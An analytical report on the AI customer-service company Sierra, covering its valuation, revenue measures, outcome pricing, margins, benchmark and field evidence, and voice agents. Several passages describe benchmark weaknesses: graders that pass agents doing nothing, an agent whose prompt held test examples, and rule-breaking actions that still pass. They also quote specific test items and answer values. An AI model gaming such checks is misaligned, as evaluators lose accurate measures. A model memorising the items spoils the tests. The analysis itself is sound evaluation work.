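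However, although Sierra met its target for the first few months, the new investors need it to grow at nearly the same pace for five more years. To triple their money in that time, again assuming that Sierra issues no new shares and ends up valued at 10 times ARR, they need ARR to reach $9 billion. That means growing 86% a year from $400 million, compared with the 88% a year from $200 million that the May investors needed.

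In its announcement, Sierra responded to fears of a bubble by pointing to its old, heavily regulated customers. Those customers are evidence of demand, but they don't show that the company is worth $30 billion. Sierra also cited the AI laboratory Anthropic's record stock market listing the week before as a sign of how quickly AI was creating value. Croucher thinks that listing helped trigger the sell-off by testing how much investors would pay for AI companies.

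### Why a higher price proves little

The November round is much weaker evidence that the May price was a bargain than a later price on a stock exchange would be, partly because so few people set the price in a private market. On a stock exchange, anyone who thinks a share is too expensive can sell it, or can borrow shares and sell those. Nobody could do that with Sierra. A private company can choose among the investors who want to buy, and the most optimistic of them will usually offer the most. Investors who thought Sierra was worth only $10 billion in November stayed out, and their opinion had no effect on the price.

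Many of the investors who bought shares already owned part of Sierra, which gave them a reason to welcome a high price. Greenoaks, for example, had led the rounds at $4.5 billion and $10 billion, so the new valuation lets it report a large gain on its older shares. Existing investors' support is still some evidence for the price, because they know Sierra's accounts better than newcomers do and are paying real money for the new shares. Lightspeed's part in setting the price is stronger evidence, because it hadn't led any of Sierra's earlier rounds and so probably had less to gain from a higher value for old shares.

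The headline valuation is also calculated as if all of a company's shares were worth the same. Investors in start-ups usually buy preferred shares, which come with protections that the founders' and employees' ordinary shares lack. The most common is a liquidation preference, the right, if the start-up is sold, to get the original investment back before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

Sierra hasn't published the round's terms, but they could matter a lot. If another company had bought Sierra for $8 billion soon after the May round, about half its valuation, the new investors' 6% stake would have entitled them to about $480 million. With a standard liquidation preference, they could have taken back their full $950 million instead, leaving less for the founders and staff. An investor with that protection can agree to a $15.8 billion valuation without believing the whole company would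 sell for that much.

A liquidation preference usually ends when a company goes public, because the preferred shares then convert to common stock. Taylor has said he wants to take Sierra public eventually. If he does, the investors will lose most of that protection just as people who think Sierra is overpriced can start betting against it.

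## How reliable the revenue is

People who defend Sierra's valuation and people who doubt it both start from its annual recurring revenue (ARR). Most of Sierra's customers pay by results, so the amount they owe varies, and Sierra has to decide how much of it to count as recurring.

### Four figures for one customer

An imaginary retailer has agreed to pay Sierra at least $600,000 a year. Its Sierra agent does more work than that covers, so the retailer pays $1.05 million for the year. The agent does $60,000 worth of work in February, when few people are shopping, and $160,000 worth in December, when many ask where their parcels are. Sierra could calculate the ARR from this customer in at least four ways.

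| Method | ARR |
|---|---|
| The minimum in the contract | $600,000 |
| February's work times 12 | $720,000 |
| All work over the past 12 months | $1,050,000 |
| December's work times 12 | $1,920,000 |

The highest figure is more than three times the lowest. The minimum is the safest, since the retailer owes it even in a bad year, but it leaves out over 40% of what the retailer pays. The December figure is the most misleading because it is calculated as if every month were as busy as December.

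The methods also differ in when a new customer starts to count. If ARR is based on the minimum, it rises by $600,000 when the retailer signs, before the agent has answered anyone, whereas if it is based on completed work, the retailer adds nothing until the agent goes live. Some software companies report signed contracts separately, as "contracted ARR", and others include them in the main figure.

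Sources pointed out in its November 2025 article on Sierra that private companies can define measures such as annual recurring revenue (ARR) however they like. Two start-ups that both announce $100 million of ARR may therefore have quite different amounts of money coming in.

Unpredictable bills are a problem for customers too. Stripe, which handles billing for the Fin agent, writes that some of Fin's users struggled to predict their bills, partly because the number of conversations varied by season. A minimum commitment gives the seller and the customer a figure to plan around.

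### What Sierra has disclosed

Taylor explained some of Sierra's method to Sources when ARR had just reached $100 million. Sierra signs contracts for at least 12 months, and often for several years. It bills a year in advance and gives customers 30 days to pay after signing. Taylor contrasted this with start-ups that multiply one good month's revenue by 12, whose ARR can fall as quickly as users leave.

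Sierra's ARR rose by about half between November 2025 and early February 2026, a period that includes the Christmas rush. Basing ARR on yearly contracts keeps that rush from exaggerating the growth, as it would if the figure were based on one busy month.

Billing a year in advance is hard to reconcile with charging only for results, because nobody knows beforehand how many problems an agent will solve that year. Most likely, customers pay up front for a minimum or expected number of results. Large companies may prefer this. According to the summary of Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, a talk Taylor gave to start-up founders, a company's purchasing rules can make a subscription easier to buy than usage-based pricing, even where charging for usage seems more logical.

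Sierra's ARR can stay high for a year or more after an agent starts to fall short. Suppose the retailer pays $1.05 million in advance for 700,000 results and the agent delivers only 500,000. Sierra could refund $300,000, let the retailer use the balance next year, or keep the money. Keeping it would protect Sierra's revenue but break the promise that customers pay for results. If the balance carries over, the retailer has less to buy next year. In all three cases, Sierra could keep reporting $1.05 million of ARR until the contract came up for renewal.

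Most of Sierra's ARR is too new to have come up for renewal. It roughly quadrupled between November 2025 and October 2026, so about three-quarters of it came from new customers or bigger contracts in those 11 months. Sierra's contracts last at least a year, so few of the new customers can have reached their first renewal. Taylor is right that a signed contract is harder to walk away from than a monthly plan, but so far the contracts are mostly evidence that customers were willing to sign, not that they will renew.

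Some of the ARR may also come from agents that haven't launched yet. Sierra added about $40 million of ARR a month between May and October, based on Sacra's estimate for May. About $75 million of October's $400 million would have come from unlaunched agents if all of that growth came from new customers, Sierra counted them when they signed, and their agents took eight weeks to launch. The true figure is probably lower, because existing customers account for some of the growth.

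Sierra could resolve much of the uncertainty about its revenue by publishing its retention rate, the share of revenue it keeps when contracts come up for renewal. In its November 2026 funding announcement, Sierra didn't give that rate or its gross margin, or explain how it calculated the $400 million.

### What counts as an outcome

Taylor told Sequoia Capital that the outcome for Sierra's median customer is an issue that the agent resolves without help. Sierra's November announcement lists more ambitious outcomes, including "a loan originated, a driver onboarded, an insurance claim paid, a subscriber saved".

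Some outcomes are easy to count but hard to credit to the agent. Suppose 1,000 people contact a radio company to cancel their subscriptions, and the agent persuades 500 to stay. If 400 of them would have stayed anyway, the agent saved only 100 subscribers, and the company could be paying for five times that many. The company could find out by sending a random sample of callers through its old cancellation process and comparing the share who stay. Without such a test, Sierra and the company can disagree about what the agent's work is worth even when they agree on the count.

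This is why Sierra wants work to be both autonomous and attributable to the software before it charges for outcomes. Its June 2026 post uses a scheme from Madhavan Ramanujam's *Charging for Intelligence* to show what happens when either quality is missing:

- Ordinary office software has neither quality. It helps people work, nobody can say exactly what it achieved, and its makers charge by the seat.
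- A language model rented from OpenAI can do a lot by itself, but it is hard to trace a particular business result to a particular request. Charging for usage suits it better.
- Cursor, a tool for programmers, produces results that are easier to trace, but people still direct much of the work. It charges for seats and adds a fee for usage.

A refund for a pair of boots passes both tests easily. A mortgage is less clear, because the lender's staff may approve the loan and the borrower may have decided to apply before talking to the agent. Sierra hopes to grow by moving from support into sales and lending, so more of its revenue could depend on results that are harder to attribute to the agent.

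Sierra charges for some work by the conversation, typically for routine interactions, according to Sacra. Its November claim that it charges for outcomes, "not usage or tokens", is therefore too sweeping. Per-conversation fees make revenue steadier because the customer pays even if the agent achieves nothing. Sierra doesn't say what share of its ARR comes from these fees.

### Customers who give up or come back

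The most awkward cases are those where nobody says whether the problem was solved. For example, a customer may ask an agent where her parcel is, get a useless answer and close the chat without replying. She might then give up for good or call the company two days later.

CX Foundation (2026) compared how four sellers define a resolution and what they charge for it. The last two columns of this table show how each seller's definition applies to the woman with the missing parcel.

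| Seller | What counts as resolved | Price | If she gives up | If she rings after two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zendesk | no repeat contact within 72 hours | $1.50 | charge | no charge |
| Fin | she confirms, or leaves without going to a person within 24 hours | $0.99 | charge | charge |
| Salesforce Help Agent | she confirms | $2.00 | no charge | no charge |
| Crescendo | ticket closed and her satisfaction rose during the chat | $1.50 (typical) | probably no charge | probably no charge |

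The same failed conversation could earn a seller $1.50 or nothing. Fin has the lowest price but also the loosest definition, so it is hard to compare sellers on price alone.

CX Foundation found no standard definition of a billable outcome and no price list for Sierra, which negotiates each contract separately. Sierra's December 2024 post on pricing doesn't cover customers who go silent or come back. Fin's *Sierra AI Pricing* advises buyers to ask whether a second contact about the same problem two days later counts as a new billable outcome. Fin competes with Sierra, and Fin's own definition would let it charge for the first contact in that case, but the question is sensible. If Sierra bills for both contacts, an agent that needs two attempts could earn the company twice as much as one that solves the problem the first time.

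With Fin, the seller's own system reports each resolution to Stripe, which adds them up and produces the bill. Sierra hasn't explained its counting process, but its software runs the conversations, so it presumably keeps the first record of what happened. Customers can check that record against their own, for example by looking for people who called again.

Checking whether the AI really resolved each conversation can take a lot of work. Siena, a similarly named seller of customer-service AI, says it has spoken to teams that go through conversations one by one to do this. One operations manager reported spending five hours a week arguing with a supplier over the count. Siena is criticising a rival pricing method and doesn't say that the supplier was Sierra. Still, such a dispute is a natural result of paying a supplier according to a judgement about its own work.

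Siena also argues that sellers will avoid hard problems, because an agent that does 99% of a job and then needs a person earns the same as one that fails completely. Sierra can weaken that incentive by charging more for difficult work. Its 2024 post distinguishes a quick answer from an issue that would normally take 20 minutes with a senior technician, but gives no prices for either.

Sierra has an incentive to keep its clients' customers talking to its AI agent for too long. It loses its fee if the agent hands a customer to a person, but it might still be paid if the customer gives up. Sierra's claim that charging for outcomes gives it and its clients the same incentives is true only if the contract excludes conversations that customers abandoned. A loose definition of a successful outcome can raise Sierra's revenue for a year, but a client that then checks the records will want a stricter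 one.

### A worked example

To see how all this affects Sierra's profits, suppose the imaginary retailer gets 1,000,000 contacts a year. That is about as many as the dental calls that the insurer Guardian recently handed to Sierra, according to Stanciuc. The retailer's staff can handle them for $6 million, assuming an average of $6 per call, chat or email.

Sierra's agent now takes every contact first and resolves 70% of them at $1.50 each. The retailer pays Sierra $1.05 million and spends another $1.8 million on staff for the remaining 300,000, so its total cost falls from $6 million to $2.85 million. The price is realistic, since Asplund says in *Sierra vs Decagon* that Sierra charges about $1.50 per resolution, roughly a tenth of what a person costs.

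Sierra pays to run every conversation, including the 300,000 that earn it nothing. Its real cost isn't public, but at an assumed $0.40 per conversation, it would spend $400,000 and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, would be 62%.

| Resolution rate | Sierra's revenue | Sierra's gross profit | Gross margin | Retailer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.35 million | $0.95 million | 70% | $1.95 million |
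| 70% | $1.05 million | $0.65 million | 62% | $2.85 million |
| 50% | $0.75 million | $0.35 million | 47% | $3.75 million |
| 30% | $0.45 million | $0.05 million | 11% | $4.65 million |

When the resolution rate drops from 70% to 50%, Sierra's revenue falls by 29% but its gross profit falls by 46%, because its costs stay the same. Below a rate of about 27%, Sierra loses money on the contract while the retailer still saves money. If Sierra had charged $1.05 for every conversation instead, its revenue would have been $1.05 million at any resolution rate, as long as the retailer didn't object.

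Salesforce Ben, a trade publication, also says that charging for outcomes puts much more risk on the seller. Sierra accepts this, writing that when it fails to deliver, "attrition and margin take a hit" in a way that doesn't happen with pricing by seat or usage. Sierra presents this as useful discipline, and it probably is, but it also makes a dollar of Sierra's ARR riskier than a dollar from a seat-based company with equally loyal customers.

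The example also leaves out staff costs. According to Sacra, dedicated AI engineers work with each of Sierra's customers, which could reduce margins as the company grows. One full-time engineer costing $250,000 a year would cut the margin on this contract from 62% to 38%. Sierra might need that engineer only for the first few months, and tools such as Ghostwriter could reduce the work further. Sierra might also record the salary as a sales or research expense, which would raise the reported gross margin without saving any money.

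Sierra would need about 380 customers of this size to produce $400 million of ARR. At a 62% gross margin, they would leave Sierra about $250 million a year to pay for everything else, including research, sales and offices.

### If models get cheaper

Language models are one of Sierra's main running costs, and Sierra bears the risk that those costs change. Model makers charge by the token, a small piece of text, but Sierra told customers in its November announcement that they needn't worry about their "token spend". A customer that pays $1.50 for a solved problem pays the same whether the agent used a thousand tokens or a hundred thousand.

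Sierra expects to benefit from this. It argues that the cost of "raw intelligence" will fall and lower the price of software sold by usage. A retained customer or a processed insurance claim will be worth as much as before, so Sierra could charge the same and keep the savings. In the example, if the cost of a conversation fell from $0.40 to $0.20 and the price stayed at $1.50, Sierra's gross margin would rise from 62% to 81%.

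Rivals' costs would fall too, which weakens this argument. Sierra can charge at most what a result is worth to the customer, and competition can push the price far below that. It seems to have done so already, since Sierra charges about a tenth of the cost of a person. Taylor told Sequoia Capital that it was easy to sell something valuable for a tenth of its current cost, but a rival can match that price or undercut it.

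With running costs at $0.20, Sierra could cut its price to about $1.21 and make the same gross profit as before. If it had to halve the price to $0.75, its margin would be 62% again, but revenue from the retailer would drop to $525,000 and gross profit would halve to $325,000. Sierra would then need twice as many resolutions to keep its ARR the same.

Taylor may expect costs to fall much further, since Sierra is aiming for $0.20 a call and then $0.02, according to TBPN Digest. If Sierra charged $0.20 per resolution, the retailer would pay it only $140,000 a year, and Sierra would have to run each conversation for no more than $0.14 to break even.

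A customer with a fixed price for three years can't demand a discount each time a model gets cheaper, so Sierra keeps the savings until the contract is renewed. Its bargaining power then depends on how easily the customer can compare prices for the work its agents do. A retailer that needs parcel enquiries answered can look up what Zendesk and Fin charge, while a lender will find it harder to compare prices for completed mortgages.

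### If costs rise instead

Gartner (2026), a research company that advises businesses on technology, forecast in January 2026 that the cost of resolving a customer service issue with generative AI will rise above $3 by 2030, more than many offshore human agents cost. It expects this because data centres are getting more expensive, AI sellers will stop subsidising their prices to win customers, and companies will use AI for more complicated work that needs more tokens and expensive specialists.

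A conversation can cost more even as models get cheaper. If the price of a token halves but an agent uses four times as many tokens to work through a problem, the cost of the conversation doubles. Sierra's agents are more likely to use extra tokens as they move from parcel enquiries to insurance claims and loans.

The reliability of Sierra's revenue depends most on whether its prices are subsidised. A company can grow very quickly by charging $0.80 for a service that costs $1 to provide, but some of its customers will leave when it raises the price. Sierra could have afforded to do this, but outsiders can't tell whether it did without knowing its gross margin. The companies that supply its AI models may also be subsidising Sierra by charging less than their services cost to provide.

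Fisher (2026) writes in *AI’s Broken Promise* that Gartner's cost forecast challenges the belief in cheap automation that has attracted billions of dollars to AI customer service. Alasdair Miller of Sabio Group, which works in the same industry, disagrees with the forecast. In Customer Service Manager's *Gartner’s AI Cost Prediction Is Wrong*, he blames usage-based pricing, under which companies "consume a lot more than they expect", and suppliers that collect their fees regardless of results.

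If Miller is right, Sierra's customers have less to fear than most, because Sierra charges them for results. But Sierra would still have to pay for the tokens. If the cost of a conversation in the example doubled to $0.80 and the price stayed at $1.50, Sierra's margin would fall to 24%. Its long contracts let it keep the savings when costs fall, but under them it would also have to cover the increase if costs rose.

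Sierra could try to charge more at renewal. At $3 per resolution, the imaginary retailer would spend $3.9 million on Sierra and staff combined, well below the $6 million it would spend on staff alone. But a company whose offshore call centre handles problems for $2.50 each would have no financial reason to stay. If Gartner's forecast is right, Sierra's cheapest work is therefore more at risk than the complicated calls that cost American companies $10 or $20.

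Gartner also predicts that new AI regulation will increase the amount of service people handle by 30% by 2028. That would raise the number of contacts handled by the retailer's staff from 300,000 to 390,000. If the agent would otherwise have resolved all of the extra 90,000, and it still took every contact first, Sierra's revenue would fall to $915,000 and its margin to 56%, even though the agent was working as well as before.

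## Whether the agents solve customers' problems

Sierra usually gets paid only when an agent finishes the job, so the company's value depends on how often that happens. The most carefully controlled evidence comes from tests with simulated customers, and Sierra's researchers wrote some of the best-known of these tests. Evidence from real customer service is more limited, and most of the public figures on Sierra's agents come from Sierra.

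### Mei Davis and the water bottle

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced *τ-bench*, a test of customer service agents, while working at Sierra. The tau stands for "tool-agent-user". The test has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task, one language model plays the customer and the tested model has to serve them. The tested model gets the company's rules and tools for reading and changing a database, such as a tool that registers a return.

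In one shop task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. Her instructions also say she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The model being tested can't see any of this and has to find out by talking to her.

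When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final version. The model passes if it registered the return of the bottle, changed nothing else, and told Mei both $54.04 and $41.64. The test is quick and objective because nobody has to judge how helpful the conversation sounded. But a model could break the shop's rules by registering the return without asking Mei to confirm it, and still pass.

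The best model in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed shop conversations and attributed 36 of the failures to the model. In just over half of those, it gave the customer wrong information or got the details of a change wrong, for example by picking the wrong lamp for an exchange. In a quarter, it took the wrong kind of action because it misunderstood the shop's rules. In the rest, it dealt with only part of a longer request.

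The researchers also ran the tests without giving the model the company's rules. GPT-4o's score fell slightly on the shop tasks, from 61.2% to 56.8%, but dropped from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks. A model can handle many returns with common sense, but it can't guess an airline's baggage allowance for each cabin and membership level. The banks and insurers that use Sierra have rules more like the airline's.

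Mistakes that change the database are especially damaging. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimated in *SABER* that each such mistake cuts the odds of success by up to 92% at the airline and 96% in the shop. A 96% cut in the odds would lower a conversation's chance of success from 80% (odds of four to one) to about 14%.

### Getting it right every time

A company with millions of customers will get the same request again and again, so Yao and colleagues also measured consistency. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If a model succeeds in c out of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the number of ways to pick k successful trials divided by the number of ways to pick any k trials. For example, a model that succeeds in three out of four trials has three successful pairs out of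 six, so its estimated pass^2 for that task is 50%.

An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt at a task has only about a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row, if the attempts are independent.

GPT-4o's pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. That is poor, but if every task had been equally hard, its 61.2% success rate per attempt would have given a pass^8 of only 2%. So GPT-4o must have succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and almost never on others.

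Failures are easier for a business to handle when they're predictable, but a resolution rate doesn't show whether they are. Imagine two agents that each complete 90% of requests. The first always fails at exchanges, which make up a tenth of the requests, and never fails at anything else. Its pass^8, the average chance of completing the same request eight times in a row, is 90%. The second has a one in ten chance of failing at any request, so its pass^8 is 43%. The company can send all exchanges to its staff and trust the first agent with everything else, but it can't tell which of the second agent's conversations to check.

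### Harder tests and higher scores

A year later, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added technical support for mobile phones, where the customer has to do some of the work. An agent can switch on roaming for an account, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 49% of these tasks and GPT-4.1 34%. Success rates were about 20 percentage points lower when models had to guide a customer than when they controlled everything themselves.

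By November 2026, the top score on this test had risen to 99.1%, equivalent to 113 of the 114 tasks, according to *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a table kept by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. The test was by then little use for comparing the best models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced it in its main index that June with a harder test about banking.

Sierra also made the banking test, which it released in March 2026 as part of *τ³-Bench*. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary bank with 698 documents on its products and procedures. On average, the agent needs information from 18.6 documents and has to use tools 9.5 times to complete a task. Some of the tools are mentioned only in the documents, so the agent has to find them there.

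One customer has lost a wallet and asks the bank to freeze a card. An agent that does so will fail, because the rules for that card and the customer's past transactions mean the agent should cancel it instead.

The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the 97 tasks, and no model had a pass^4 above 13.4%. When Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the best score rose only to 39.7%, and models still often misapplied the rules. GPT-5.2 also took about nine times as long as Claude Opus 4.5 to reach a similar score, which would mean a long wait for customers.

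Scores on this test have roughly doubled. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, and two other models were within a point of it.

| Test | Best score at launch | Later top score |
|---|---|---|
| Airline (2024) | 35.2% | 83.1%, without the faulty tasks |
| Phone support (2025) | 49% | 99.1% |
| Banking (2026) | 25.5% | 51.3% |

The comparisons are rough. The airline figure comes from *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a Princeton University table that covers only 26 of the original 50 tasks. The banking scores date from both before and after a change in August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a new version of the test that corrected some grading errors. The banking table may also lack the newest models, because the company dropped the test from its main index in September.

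The replacement benchmark covers work in finance, sales, support and other departments, and its tasks are private so that developers can't train models on them. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed every objective without breaking a rule in 41.6% of the tasks.

These results support Sierra's existing business more than its plans. Models can now handle well-defined support problems, such as a phone with no signal, at least when the customer is simulated. They still fail about half the time at a bank with complicated procedures, and Sierra's investors are counting on the company to do much more work for banks, insurers and lenders.

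### Mistakes in the answer key

Errors in the test caused some of the failures. Princeton's page on the full airline set, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists 24 of the 50 tasks with known problems. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy didn't allow it to cancel. A model that followed the rules would fail those tasks, so GPT-4o's 35.2% in 2024 probably understated its ability.

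*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert review of 112 conversations from the later version of the shop test. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 11. Eight verdicts were too harsh and three too generous, so correcting them would raise the model's score by about 4.5 points. In one case, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the answer key listed $1,628 because it included the cancelled flights. The researchers classify this as a retail task, although it is clearly an airline one. They also promote their own test, which gives them a reason to find fault with others.

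The undeserved passes are more worrying for anyone relying on a high score. In one, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a person without returning anything. The agent still passed because the database matched the expected version. *Veritas* (2026) found tasks in the 2025 test on which the checking program can't distinguish a correct conversation from one where the agent does nothing. On 33 others, the program rejects doing nothing but accepts at least one almost correct result. It catches only 53% of these near misses on average.

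The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found that the customer made errors in 40% of the shop conversations they checked, including critical errors in 12%. In phone support, they reduced these figures to 16% and 6% by giving the customer a simulated phone whose settings limited what the customer could do.

Careful checking can fix many of these problems. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), an outside extension with emotional customers, reports a manual review of all 580 of its tasks, 101 of which had to be corrected before use. Sierra has also revised its original tasks, and credits outsiders, including Amazon and Anthropic, for many of the corrections. Princeton dealt with a different problem in December 2025, when it removed one agent's results from *TAU-bench Airline* because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test.

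### A seller writing the exam

Sierra has a commercial interest in the results of these tests. The 2024 paper concluded that simple agents perform poorly, "highlighting the need for more sophisticated agent architectures", which Sierra sells. A company in that position might be tempted to choose tasks that make ordinary language models look bad.

Sierra's choices probably haven't distorted the scores much. It published the code and the tasks, which let outsiders find the mistakes, and both Princeton and Artificial Analysis run the tests themselves. Ordinary models also nearly solved its phone support test within 18 months of publication, which suggests Sierra wasn't trying to make them look hopeless.

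A bigger limitation is that the published scores are for language models with basic instructions and tools, not for Sierra's product. Sierra adds supervisors, predefined workflows and testing for each customer, which should help, but the scores don't show by how much. Sierra could find out by running its own agent on the banking test and comparing the result with the scores of the models it rents. If its agent scored much higher, that would be strong evidence that customers are paying for more than access to a model.

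Real customers are also harder to serve than simulated ones in some ways. Each task in the test spells out what the customer wants so that there is only one correct outcome. A real customer may change her mind, leave halfway through, or want something the rules don't mention. But a company using Sierra can keep improving its agent on the requests it actually gets, whereas the test measures how a model handles an unfamiliar business from the start.

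### Studies of real customer service

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known field study, is about AI that helps staff. It covers 5,172 customer support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times. The assistant suggested replies, and the workers decided whether to use them. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers got faster and improved the quality of their work, while the best workers got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

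This is good evidence that AI can improve customer service, because the gradual introduction let the researchers compare workers who had the assistant with workers who didn't have it yet. It is much weaker evidence about Sierra, because a worker can notice a bad suggestion and ignore it, but when Sierra's agent works alone, only the customer is there to notice a mistake.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report an experiment with 70,000 job applicants, some interviewed by a person and others by an AI voice agent that held the whole conversation by itself. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both cases. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more of the applicants were in the job after 30 days. So an AI can gather information from strangers at least as well as trained staff. But the AI interviewer didn't have to apply a refund policy or change anyone's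 account, the steps where Cuadron and colleagues found that errors do the most damage.

A similar trial would be easy to design for customer service. A company could send a random half of its callers to Sierra's agent and the rest to its staff, then compare how many had to call again within a week, how satisfied they were and how many refunds went out by mistake. Random assignment matters because AI agents often get the easier requests, which would make them look better than the staff who handle the harder ones. Sierra's funding announcements don't include a trial like this.

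### Singtel, Cigna and "billions" of interactions

Sierra provides a few figures from named customers. It said in its May 2026 announcement that the telecoms company Singtel had resolution rates of over 70%, and that the insurer Cigna had cut the time it takes to authenticate a patient by 80%.

Singtel's 70% figure is impressive if it covers every kind of request and doesn't count customers who gave up as resolved. Sierra doesn't say whether it meets these conditions, or what rate Singtel's previous system achieved. If that system already resolved 50 of every 100 enquiries, such as balance checks and opening hours, an agent that resolved 70 would save staff another 20. If it resolved only ten, the agent would save them another 60.

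Cigna's 80% cut in the time taken to authenticate patients covers only the identity check, which comes before anybody can help with the problem they called about. The cut could mean going from five minutes to one, or from 50 seconds to ten. Either would please callers, but a patient can get through the check quickly and still not find out why the insurer refused a claim.

Both figures come from a sales announcement, and Sierra presumably picked them because they were good. Singtel and Cigna were willing to be named and would probably object to a plainly false number, which lends the figures some support. But the two companies may not be typical of the hundreds that Sierra serves.

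Sierra says in the same announcement that agents built on Sierra are "powering billions of customer interactions", but this doesn't show how many problems the agents solved. At about $1.50 per resolution, the company's revenue in the year before the deal would pay for roughly 70 million resolutions, while "billions" implies at least two billion interactions, nearly 30 times as many. The gap may exist because Sierra is counting single messages or several years of conversations, or because large customers pay far less than $1.50 per resolution.

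### Klarna changes course

The Swedish payments company Klarna has published more about its results than most companies, although it built its assistant with OpenAI, not Sierra. In February 2024, Klarna announced that the assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna also said that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25% and that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff.

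By May 2025, Klarna was recruiting people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. He wanted customers always to have the option of speaking to a person. Klarna still kept the assistant and continued to expand its use, although some people took the hiring as proof that AI customer service had failed. In November 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff.

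Klarna's experience fits a market in which AI does most of the routine work and people remain available for the rest, which would still leave Sierra plenty to sell. But it also shows that a company can decide its service has got worse even when an agent takes on two-thirds of its chats, about the same share that Singtel's agent resolves. The remaining third includes many of the customers with the hardest problems, and they suffer most if a company cuts its staff too far.

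Many customers dislike the idea of AI service. In a December 2023 Gartner survey of 5,728 customers, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. The survey is now old, and many respondents had probably used only chatbots that quoted help pages. Someone who gets a refund from an AI agent in two minutes might feel differently. Still, the worry is reasonable when the agent's seller loses its fee if the customer is passed to a person.

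### The cost of a wrong answer

A Canadian tribunal has ruled on who is responsible when a chatbot misstates a company's policy. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

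In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, to a customer its chatbot had misled. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, but the tribunal held it responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but any company that uses an agent to serve customers should expect them to argue that it is responsible for what the agent says.

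The sum was trivial for an airline, but software can repeat a mistake much faster than a person. If Air Canada's chatbot had misled 10,000 customers in the same way, the airline would have owed about C$8 million. If an agent issues a wrong refund, the company might also lose the money before anyone complains. In its announcements, Sierra doesn't describe any costly errors by its agents or say how often they happen.

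Even a low error rate could erase the savings. The imaginary retailer saves $4.50 each time Sierra's agent resolves a conversation that an employee would otherwise handle. If one in every 100 of those conversations included a mistake that cost the retailer $450, it would save nothing. These mistakes might not show up in the resolution rate, because a customer who gets a refund she wasn't entitled to has no reason to call back.

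## Handing phone calls to AI

Sierra's agents handle more phone calls than chats, so tests of written conversations miss much of what makes their work difficult. The company launched voice agents in October 2024, and Sacra says voice had overtaken text on the platform by October 2025. It may have happened sooner, since Sierra called voice "our biggest channel" when it announced its purchase of the voice start-up Receptive AI, less than a year after the launch.

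Calls matter to the valuation because they are expensive. Sierra's *Voice turns one* says AI can lower the cost of a call "from dollars to cents". Without calls, Sierra could not reach much of Taylor's $400 billion market. Sierra also describes the phone network as "the last major analog communication channel". Companies have long been able to test two versions of a web page and keep the better one, and voice agents let them do the same with a phone greeting.

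In the same post, Sierra said it expected to handle "hundreds of millions" of conversations in 2025. Sacra's ARR estimates imply revenue of roughly $65 million that year, so even with 200 million conversations, Sierra would have earned about 33 cents per conversation. That again suggests that Sierra earns nothing from many conversations or that large customers pay far less than $1.50 per resolution.

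### Between the question and the answer

Suppose the woman with the tight boots phones the shop instead of opening the chat window. According to Sierra's *Engineering low-latency voice agents*, each time she speaks, the agent turns her speech into text, works out what to do, and turns its reply into speech.

The agent first has to detect that the caller has finished speaking. A program called a voice activity detector labels each short segment of audio as speech or silence. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial from Salesforce's research group, uses one that checks 32 milliseconds at a time and treats 700 milliseconds of silence as the end of a turn. If the caller pauses for a second halfway through her order number, that agent will start talking over her. A longer threshold would prevent this but delay every reply.

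Sierra trained its own detector for noisy calls with several people talking, and says it reacts hundreds of milliseconds faster than standard ones. Lukacsy and Jain explain in *Building voice AI that can keep up with real conversations* that Cisco's system also checks whether the caller is in the middle of a string of digits.

Transcription runs while the caller is still talking. Once the text is final, a language model looks up the order and applies the returns policy, much as it would in a chat. Sierra saves time by loading a known customer's orders as soon as she calls and by running independent tasks, such as checking for abuse and fetching data, in parallel. It also sends the same request to several model suppliers and uses the fastest valid answer, so one slow supplier doesn't delay the caller, though Sierra presumably pays more than one of them for the same reply.

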